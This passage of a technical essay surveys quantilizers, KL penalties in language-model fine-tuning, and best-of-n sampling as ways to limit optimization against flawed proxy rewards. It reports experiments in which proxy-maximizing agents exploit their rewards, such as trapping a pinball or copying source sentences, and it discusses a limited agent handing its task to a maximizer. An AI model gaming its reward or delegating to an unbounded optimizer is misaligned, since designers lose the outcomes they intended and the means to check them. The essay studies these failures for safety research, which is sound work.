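Q-learning got stuck on the false tile in every version. The quantilizers did better throughout, although their results varied a lot from run to run. The formula recommends δ = 0.8 for this grid. That was the best setting with four goal tiles but the worst with one, where high rewards are too rare for the theorem to apply. Even so, its result of 0.049 there is surprisingly low, since only two tiles pass the threshold and an even choice between them would average 0.45.

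Everitt and colleagues also speculated that a quantilizer in the boat race would probably need to give up only about 20 percent of its score to choose from a wide range of winning routes.

Their general version, for agents that can't stay in one place, was only theoretical because it requires estimating the value of every possible policy. Vanessa Kosoy made more progress on the computation with a version that caps how often the agent visits each state compared with the base policy, and assumes that the total harm is the sum of harms in individual states. An earlier post by Kosoy showed how to approximate the best such policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, April 2018) showed that an exact solution is also possible in polynomial time. Planning many steps ahead with a quantilizer is therefore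 not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning, at least when the agent already knows how its environment works.

### When the guarantee fails

Carey asked what happens when the proxy can also miss benefits. The true objective is now the proxy plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative, and the base policy is human demonstrations. The only other information is that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The best strategy depends on how extreme the hidden reward can be.

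| Hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilizing |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Either maximizing the proxy or imitating people |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitating people |

In the trading example, if no action could cause more than 50 in damage, the maximizer would keep at least 950 of its 1,000 profit, so caution would be wasteful.

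The case with no limits is more worrying. Suppose people choose actions A and B equally often, and A scores slightly higher. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks A. If A has a hidden cost of a million and B has a hidden benefit of a million, the two cancel out in the demonstrations, so the base policy looks harmless, but the quantilizer incurs the cost without the benefit. Real actions with large and unpredictable long-run effects might be like this.

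Carey then tested quantilizers in three modified games. In each one, the program ranked recordings of human play by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction.

| Game | Proxy | What the designer wants | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Move forward and stay up | 3,835 |
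| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

An agent trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than this agent every time, though the theory did not guarantee that they would.

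Quantilizers did not consistently beat plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly did better in Hopper, but larger values of q helped little there, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but this is fully true only of the maximizing agent. Anyone who can build a quantilizer can also use the base policy alone, so a quantilizer is worth having only if it does better.

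Quantilizers also did best in Hopper, even though it did not meet the conditions of the theorem. Only Video Pinball met them, because its hidden reward was never positive. Carey points out that the networks only approximated the ideal quantilizer and learned from samples of the base policy. A shortage of data may have contributed to the mismatch, since the Video Pinball quantilizer had only 38 games to learn from at q = 0.1.

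In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from the same year, Carey listed the conditions a real task would have to meet for quantilization to be useful. Doing modestly better than a person must be enough, and the person must have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. The AI must not make huge unseen benefits less frequent, and the score must rise steeply enough to justify leaving the base policy. Carey considered quantilization one of the best ideas in AI safety so far but left open whether any important task met these conditions.

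### Claimed and actual rediscoveries

Carey also wrote that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) had independently rediscovered quantilization as a method for planning. In *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*, they trained a neural network to predict how a simulated robot arm would move, then searched for actions that would earn a high reward according to those predictions. With simpler prediction models, the search exploited the models' mistakes and found plans in which an object moved before anything touched it, or the arm passed straight through the object.

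To fix this, they added a second network that learned what the action sequences in the training data looked like. The planner searched over the inputs to this network instead of over all possible actions, so its plans resembled the smooth movements the prediction model had seen. Across 100 target positions per task, this method gave the best real performance and the smallest gap between predicted and actual reward.

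Mishra and colleagues share Taylor's diagnosis and the aim of staying near familiar behaviour. But their planner searched for the single best plan instead of sampling from a top fraction, and they proved no bound on harm. Carey's analysis implies that an agent that settles on one action from a continuous range can suffer unlimited hidden losses. They rediscovered only the general advice, so this is a weaker example of duplicated work than Carey's remark suggests. They also measured something new, and published it two months before the grid experiments of Everitt and colleagues.

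A closer case of rediscovery came from within the alignment community. *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the LessWrong forum, lists 19 from 2015 to 2025, including a January 2023 proposal by Jeremy Gillen. Taylor's guarantee requires designers to know how much harm the base policy does, which they usually don't. Gillen suggested using a generalization bound, a limit on how wrong a learned model is on average on new cases similar to its training data. Developers can estimate one by testing the model on data held back from training.

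Suppose such a test limits a learned proxy's average error under the base policy. Under a policy with density ratios of at most 1/q, the average error is at most 1/q times that limit, so designers can look for the policy with the best worst-case true value. In the trading example, a limit of 1 on expected harm led to q = 0.25. A limit of 0.1 would lead to q = 0.05, so a more reliable proxy allows harder optimization.

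Taylor had already proved in January 2016 that a quantilizer is the best policy when the bound limits the average gap between proxy and true value. Gillen learned of that proof only a few days before publishing. But Gillen used a different kind of bound, based on how much probability the learned model assigns to the true values, which sometimes leads to a different policy. When the model's predictions for the highest-scoring actions are very uncertain, the best policy drops those actions as well as the low-scoring ones. This extended Taylor's result, although Gillen tried it only on toy examples with an invented bound.

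Rare disasters make such bounds hard to obtain. The traders cause a crash once in 10,000 actions, so a test on 1,000 actions would include a crash only about 10 percent of the time. Otherwise, the measured harm would be zero, and the designers would be tempted to choose a very small q.

### Repeated decisions

The most serious technical objection is that the guarantee covers only one decision. If an agent quantilizes each of T decisions separately, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1, six decisions can make a harmful sequence a million times more likely.

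The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, which restores the original limit but lowers performance. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 twice, aiming for a large total, and its base policy picks uniformly.

| Method, with q = 1/8 | Average total | Largest density ratio for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.00 | 1 |
| Quantilize the pair | 1.67 | 8 |
| Quantilize each number | 1.88 | 64 |

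If the harm from each decision adds up, separate quantilization still limits the total harm to at most 1/q times the base policy's. Kosoy's method relies on an assumption of this kind. Taylor gave a counterexample. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy chooses between the two at random. Another computer records the orders as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. The agent at most doubles the probability of any single order, but together its orders could spell out a dangerous program. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that steps that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

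### A few bits of optimization

Another objection is that a quantilizer is little more than an optimizer with a small output. Suppose both can consult the same long list of strategies drawn at random from the base policy. Roughly one in every 1/q strategies is in the top fraction q, so an optimizer can point to one using about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 10 bits for q = 0.001. MIRI's researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its outputs and were not satisfied with the idea, so by this argument they should not be satisfied with quantilizers either.

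However, the equivalence is in how well the two agents score, while their safety depends on what is in the list. Ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand plans. If people might have made those plans, the choice can make any of them at most about a thousand times more likely, which is also why best-of-n sampling approximates a quantilizer. If the list consists of random computer programs, a ten-bit choice might turn out to be something no person would have tried.

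MIRI discusses the related risk that a limited agent could hand its task to an unlimited one. An agent that only needs a good enough result might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would surely deliver one. A quantilizer will rarely do this if the base policy rarely does. But if human engineers would build a maximizer in 1 percent of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so in 10 percent.

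### Where the base policy comes from

All of these replies depend on a good base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause one in every thousand decisions. A base policy that rarely succeeds is just as much of a problem. Random motor commands would almost never lead a robot to make coffee, so q would have to be so small that the limit on harm became meaningless. If people steering the robot with a joystick succeed half the time, a quantilizer based on their behaviour with q = 0.25 could succeed every time while causing at most four times as much harm as they do.

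The uniform base policy that Everitt and colleagues used is convenient for proofs but hard to trust in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power (2022)* analyses decision rules including quantilizers with a uniform base policy and agents that maximize expected utility. It warns that, for most goals they could be given, such rules favour options that keep more outcomes available.

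If the base policy imitates one person, a very accurate model might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose from. A less accurate model offers more variety, but some of it comes from the model's own mistakes, which nobody has reason to trust. For chatbots, a language model trained on human writing offers a wide range of plausible answers, and developers soon used one as the base policy, with a KL penalty instead of a cap on the density ratio.

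## The KL penalty in language-model training

With a KL penalty, a change in behaviour is worthwhile only if the extra reward exceeds the added penalty for moving away from the base policy. Control theorists were using such penalties by 2009, six years before Taylor proposed quantilizers, and their reasons were unrelated to faulty rewards.

### From control theory to language models

In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) wanted a faster way to work out how best to control a system that changes over time, such as a jet engine or a network router. This usually requires a search over the possible actions at every step. Todorov instead let the agent choose the probabilities of the next state directly, and penalized it by the KL divergence of those probabilities from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system behaves without control.

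One of Todorov's examples is a fair coin that gives the agent a penalty of 1 when it lands heads and none when it lands tails. If the agent leaves the coin alone, the average penalty is 0.5. The agent could make the coin always land tails, but the KL divergence would then add a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, which is worse than doing nothing. The best choice is to reduce the probability of heads to 27 percent, which brings the total penalty, including the KL divergence, to 0.38.

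Todorov chose KL divergence because it makes the equations for the best policy linear, and computers can solve linear equations quickly. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, the method found shortest paths about five times faster than a standard algorithm. Todorov took the objectives in these problems as given and did not use the penalty to guard against mistakes in them.

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) interpreted the same term differently, as the cost of thinking. An antelope that considers every escape route will be caught before it finishes, so a theory of decisions should include this cost. They assumed that the cost depends only on probabilities, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that reaching a less likely outcome costs more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions, so the cost of moving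 from habitual to better behaviour is proportional to the KL divergence between them. An agent with no resources for thinking follows its habits, and its choices improve as its resources grow, until it always picks the best option when they are unlimited.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the penalty to neural networks that generate sequences, using it to improve computer-written melodies. They first trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following rules of melody, such as staying in key, and penalizing it for diverging from the original network. The share of notes in overly repetitive passages fell from 63 percent to almost zero. Without the penalty, the music drifted so far from real songs that the original network assigned the notes no higher probability than random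 ones.

Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what the network had learned and keep its output varied. They also wrote that hand-made rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". In their second experiment, for example, they rewarded a network for designing molecules that resembled drugs, and noticed that it could exploit the reward by writing the symbol for nitrogen repeatedly or producing very long chains of carbon. They added further penalties by hand to stop this, but the trained network still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Part of the reason was that the original network also assigned carbon a high probability, and a KL penalty does little to discourage an exploit that is already likely under the original network.

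Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model. They started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text. They trained a reward model on these choices and then trained GPT-2 to maximize

$$R(y) = U(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

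Here U is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the second term equals β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty to encourage varied output, to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic when people judge only its style.

People preferred continuations from the model trained with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 88 percent of the time when the aim was positive sentiment, and 86 percent when it was vivid description. The summarization results were more troubling. The models that Ziegler and colleagues trained with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet people preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues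 suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The penalty could not correct for this, because the mistake was in the human judgments and the original model already copied some of the time.

### Tuning the strength of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

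$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} - D_{\mathrm{target}}}{D_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\mathrm{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

Suppose the target divergence is 6 nats, as it was for vivid description, and the policy has reached 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the formula caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after about 35 updates. If the divergence is below the target, β shrinks and the policy can move more freely.

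This idea also had a precedent. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO, the training algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used, included a version that doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*. Developers later returned to a small fixed β, and many have dropped the penalty when training on automatic checks.

### The optimal policy

Todorov, Ortega and Braun, and Ziegler and colleagues all give the same formula for the best policy, in different notation. The quantity to maximize is

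$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Consider the policy that multiplies each output's base probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives U(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the base policy and leaves

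$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

If one output scores a point more than another, the optimal policy raises its probability relative to the other by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries, with rewards scaled to have a variance of 1 under the base policy, so the optimal policy would be very far from the base policy. But training may stop well short of the optimum. In a test with a known reward, they found a significant gap between the trained policy and the optimum after two million outputs, although longer training mostly closed it. Some of the protection that developers attribute to the penalty may therefore come from stopping early.

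The penalty's effect also depends on how developers program it. The simplest estimate of KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over outputs sampled from the policy. This estimate is correct on average, but if a program differentiates it directly while treating the samples as fixed, the expected gradient is zero and the term has no systematic effect on the policy. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some common training methods follow principles for estimating the divergence accurately without accounting for the term's role in changing the model.

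### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that it would be a problem even if the reward were perfect, because a model that always gives the same output can't offer variety or show how uncertain it is. Someone who only wants the best answer might disagree, and someone who wants variety could include it in the reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a case for the single best output in tasks such as translation, but point out that a model's most likely output is often poor.

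"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" explains how the penalty prevents collapse by reading the formula for the optimal policy as Bayes' theorem. The base policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior, or updated belief.

For example, suppose the base policy gives a polite answer 60 percent of the time and a rude one 40 percent. Readers accept the polite answer with probability 0.9 and the rude one with probability 0.3. If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance probability and β is 1, the optimal policy is polite with probability

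$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.82$$

This is also the probability that an answer was polite, given that a reader accepted it.

Korbak and colleagues trace the mathematics to an existing framework, control as inference, and Ortega and Braun had already used the same formula for both actions and beliefs. But the Bayesian reading explained why models trained with a KL penalty keep the fluency and variety of the base policy, something many users of the penalty had not understood. It also separated choosing a target distribution from reaching it. A model can misbehave because the target was wrong or because training did not get close enough to it. Developers can also approximate a target without training, for instance by discarding unacceptable outputs and sampling again.

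Korbak and colleagues acknowledged the theory's limits. It did not explain why reward in earlier experiments had grown roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and it gave little guidance on choosing settings. It also took the reward model as given, so if that model is wrong, the policy updates on false evidence.

The KL penalty gives only limited protection against collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for every correct answer, tend to produce an optimal policy that itself lacks variety. With a weak penalty of β = 0.05, a difference in reward of half a point multiplies relative probability by about 22,000. With equal rewards, if the base policy gives one correct solution 100 times as often as another, the optimal policy will too.

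### Was it quantilization by accident?

Some writers on alignment forums describe the KL penalty as quantilization that the field adopted by accident. They say developers added the penalty to keep the text coherent and were not looking for a safety technique.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep text coherent, but they also said that it kept the policy where the reward model was valid. Jaques and colleagues had raised the problem of untrustworthy rewards three years earlier. The developers took the penalty from control theory and deliberately applied it to imperfect rewards. Its formula is older than Taylor's proposal of quantilization, so the penalty was not a rediscovery of that idea.

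The Bayesian reading gives a way to check the claim that quantilization and the KL penalty are essentially the same. Korbak and colleagues note that evidence can be a simple yes or no. If a chatbot must never curse, the target distribution gives cursing outputs zero probability and scales up all the others by the same factor. If an output must instead be in the top fraction q by proxy score, the target distribution is a quantilizer. Both methods therefore update the same base policy, but a quantilizer uses only the ranking of outputs, whereas a KL penalty also uses the size of their scores, which matters when a reward model gives an exploit a very high score.

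Suppose a harmful output has a base probability of 0.001 and, because of an error in the reward model, a proxy reward of 10. Every other output has a reward of about 1, with differences just large enough to rank them. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the harmful output with probability

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{10}}{0.001\,e^{10} + 0.999\,e^{1}} \approx 0.89$$

A developer could instead set a KL budget of log 10, or 2.3 nats, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward within it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same KL divergence, because it makes every output it keeps exactly ten times as likely.

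| Policy | KL divergence | Harmful output | Its density ratio | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.01 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 5.8 nats | 89% | 890 | 9.0 |
| KL budget of log 10 | 2.3 nats | 43% | 432 | 4.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 1% | 10 | 1.09 |

The policy with a KL limit gives the harmful output 43 times as often as the quantilizer, although both are equally far from the base policy in KL divergence. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within its limit while making one output much more likely and barely changing the rest. A quantilizer caps how much more likely each output can become.

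The gap grows as the harmful output becomes rarer.

| Base probability of harmful output | Highest probability within 2.3 nats | Highest probability with a quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 43% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 20% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a billion | 13% | 0.000001% |

Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers does not carry over to the KL penalty. If designers make the base policy a million times safer, a quantilizer's optimized policy also becomes a million times safer. With a KL budget, the same improvement only reduces the worst case from 43 percent to 13 percent. Later proofs give conditions under which the penalty can fail completely.

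The quantilizer's proxy reward, however, barely rises, from 1.01 to 1.09. If the rare output deserved its high score, the policy with a KL budget would be much better. A quantilizer gives up most of the benefit of rare, excellent outputs because it can't distinguish them from exploits.

A KL penalty can also provide a cap on the density ratio if designers know the largest possible reward. Because Z is at least the exponential of the base policy's average reward divided by β, the optimal policy satisfies

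$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le \exp\left(\frac{U_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]}{\beta}\right)$$

In the example, β = 3.9 gives a cap of about 10, and the policy chooses the harmful output about 1 percent of the time, as the quantilizer does. But if the harmful output scored 20 instead of 10, the policy would choose it 12 percent of the time with the same β. The quantilizer would still choose it only 1 percent of the time, because the output's rank would be the same.

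The penalty does have practical advantages over quantilization. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and the logarithm of the density ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The penalty therefore applies to the whole answer and avoids the compounding that occurs when an agent quantilizes each step separately. It is also easy to estimate, because developers only need to sample an answer and compare the probabilities that the trained and base models give it. Quantilizing over whole answers, by contrast, requires a way to find the top fraction of everything the base policy might write.

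Neither method helps much if the base policy is harmful. Korbak and colleagues point out that language models reproduce offensive and dishonest material from their training data.

### Resetting the reference

Both methods limit movement away from a reference, but developers can change that reference. For example, they might train a model in several stages and measure divergence in each stage from the model produced by the previous one. The final model can then be far from the original even if each stage changes it only slightly.

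After one stage, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ multiplied by e^(U/β). If this becomes the new reference and training continues with the same reward, the next optimal policy multiplies by e^(U/β) again. After i stages,

$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{iU(y)/\beta}$$

A single stage with a penalty of β/i would produce this policy. In the example above, β = 3.9 seemed reasonably safe, but it stops being safe after a few stages. Quantilizing repeatedly has a similar effect because the caps multiply.

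| Stages | Harmful output, KL penalty with β = 3.9 | Harmful output, quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 91% | 100% |

Resets can still improve results in practice. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four models to summarize Reddit posts. A separate, larger reward model served as the true objective. It labelled the training data and judged the summaries. The table shows how often it preferred a model's summary to the reference summary.

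| Model | Fixed KL penalty | Penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

According to the formula, a weaker fixed penalty should work as well as resets. When Ackermann and colleagues tried weaker penalties on the smaller Pythia model, no value of β matched the results with resets. They suggest that long training between resets leads the model to behaviour whose reward hardly varies with small changes, and that the reward model tends to be more accurate for such behaviour. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the reward model's error fell along with the model's sensitivity to small changes. On a second dataset, made up of general instructions, however, resets did slightly better than a fixed penalty for the smallest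 of three models and worse for the other two.

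## Best-of-n sampling and the measurement of overoptimization

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward model without further training the language model. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. When n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base policy, and a larger n means stronger optimization. Each reply takes n times as much computation to produce. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trace the method to a 2020 paper on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues.

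### Two limits on how far best-of-n can move

Best-of-n can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws. An answer with base probability π₀(y) has at most an nπ₀(y) chance of appearing, so its density ratio is never more than n. Taylor's argument for quantilizers then carries over with n in place of 1/q. If c(y) is a harm that the proxy leaves out and that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[c] \;\le\; n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

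Best-of-100 therefore does at most 100 times as much expected harm as the base policy.

The limit on KL divergence comes from ranks. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. If no single answer is likely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and the highest of n such ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. This is also the density ratio, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

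For n = 100, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base distribution is 3.6 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same cap on the density ratio, but the two methods differ in other ways.

| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 99 |
| Answers from the top 1 percent | 63% | 100% |
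| Chance of outscoring a random answer from the base policy | 99.0% | 99.5% |

For the same guarantee against harm, the quantilizer gets a higher score than best-of-n sampling, as Taylor's theorem implies. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n sampling scores higher. A quantilizer with q = 0.027 matches best-of-n's divergence of 3.6 nats but outscores a random answer only 98.7 percent of the time. However, its density ratio never exceeds 37.

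Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, made much the same comparison under another name. They analysed "rewind-and-repeat", in which a model keeps writing answers until one reaches a threshold score, and concluded that best-of-n wins more often for a given KL divergence. Rewind-and-repeat produces the same distribution as a quantilizer with q equal to the chance that a single answer reaches the threshold. They don't mention quantilizers, or that a quantilizer caps the density ratio lower than best-of-n does, which is the main reason to prefer a quantilizer.

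### A formula that was only an upper bound

For several years, researchers including Stiennon et al. and Gao et al. treated log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. In January 2024, Beirami et al. showed that it is only an upper bound.

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, so the true divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and keeps growing. The formula fails because the n draws contain repeats, and drawing the same answer again adds no optimization.

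If no answer has a probability above δ under the base policy, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 100 and δ of one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02 nats, so the formula is nearly exact for long, varied answers. But for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at n of about 20. Earlier papers had therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves from the base policy, which made the method look slightly worse than it was.

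Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound again that June under weaker assumptions, which allow different answers to share a score and the set of possible answers to be infinite. Mroueh also gave conditions under which the formula is exact and proved similar bounds for other measures, including chi-squared divergence. The proof relies mainly on a description of ranked samples that Alfréd Rényi published in 1953. Both papers improved a guarantee using mathematics that had existed for decades.

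### Measuring overoptimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can optimize against a reward model before true quality falls. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

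The gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the base policy's score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The number *a* describes the early gains, and *b* describes how quickly further optimization cancels them. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues linked a lower value of *a* to regressional Goodhart, since selecting on a noisy score always selects partly for noise. They attributed *b* mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy moves toward answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

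With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at n of about 150, while the proxy score keeps rising. In general, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), so halving b doubles the best achievable gold score.

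Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. For best-of-n, however, they chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results accurately. Among the results covered so far, this is the clearest case of a prediction later confirmed by measurement. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes. They found no good formula for the proxy score.

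Larger reward models were harder to exploit. b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

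The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher gold score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimize. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without any benefit, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

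Their results cast doubt on relying on a KL penalty. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. The gold score followed the same path as it did without the penalty and stopped sooner, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. They warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how much the policy changes at each step. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

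Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's paper among approaches to reducing overoptimization, but don't mention that best-of-n, one of the two methods they use, satisfies Taylor's bound. The bound would have guaranteed little in their largest experiment, where it allows 60,000 times the base policy's harm.

The study's main weakness is its gold model, which has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. The experiments would miss the damage done by any shared mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that their setup also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

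### Checking and explaining the curves

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoided the first problem by using tasks with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. Accuracy under best-of-n fell once n became large enough. The decline began at a smaller n when the reward model was trained on general preference data instead of on the specific task. The rise and fall therefore doesn't depend on using one reward model to judge another, although these results don't test the formulas themselves.

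Mroueh explained why the square root of KL divergence appears at all. Gao and colleagues and others had found in experiments that the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to it. The simplest case is a reward that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the base policy. Shifting the whole distribution up by an amount g costs g²/2σ² in KL divergence, so

$$g = \sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

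Doubling the gain takes at least four times the divergence. Mroueh proved that this limit holds for any policy if extreme rewards are at least as rare as in a normal distribution, so a better training algorithm could not beat it. For best-of-100, the limit is a gain of 2.69 standard deviations, and the actual average gain for a normal distribution is 2.51. The limit applies to the score being optimized, and Mroueh also showed that the limit on the gold score is lower when the proxy overestimates the selected answers.

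### Best-of-n as a trained policy

By early 2024, several experiments had found that best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same KL divergence, but nobody had a theory to explain why. That April, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues wrote in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that no relationship between the two methods was known, and proved that the two become equivalent as answers get longer, provided log n equals the KL budget.

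The proof unrealistically assumes that a model picks each token independently of the others and that the reward is a sum over tokens. It also requires enormous values of n. A budget of 0.1 nats per token requires about 22,000 samples for an answer of 100 tokens, and about 10⁴³ for one of 1,000. The theorem helps explain why best-of-n works, but it can't explain good results at n = 16.

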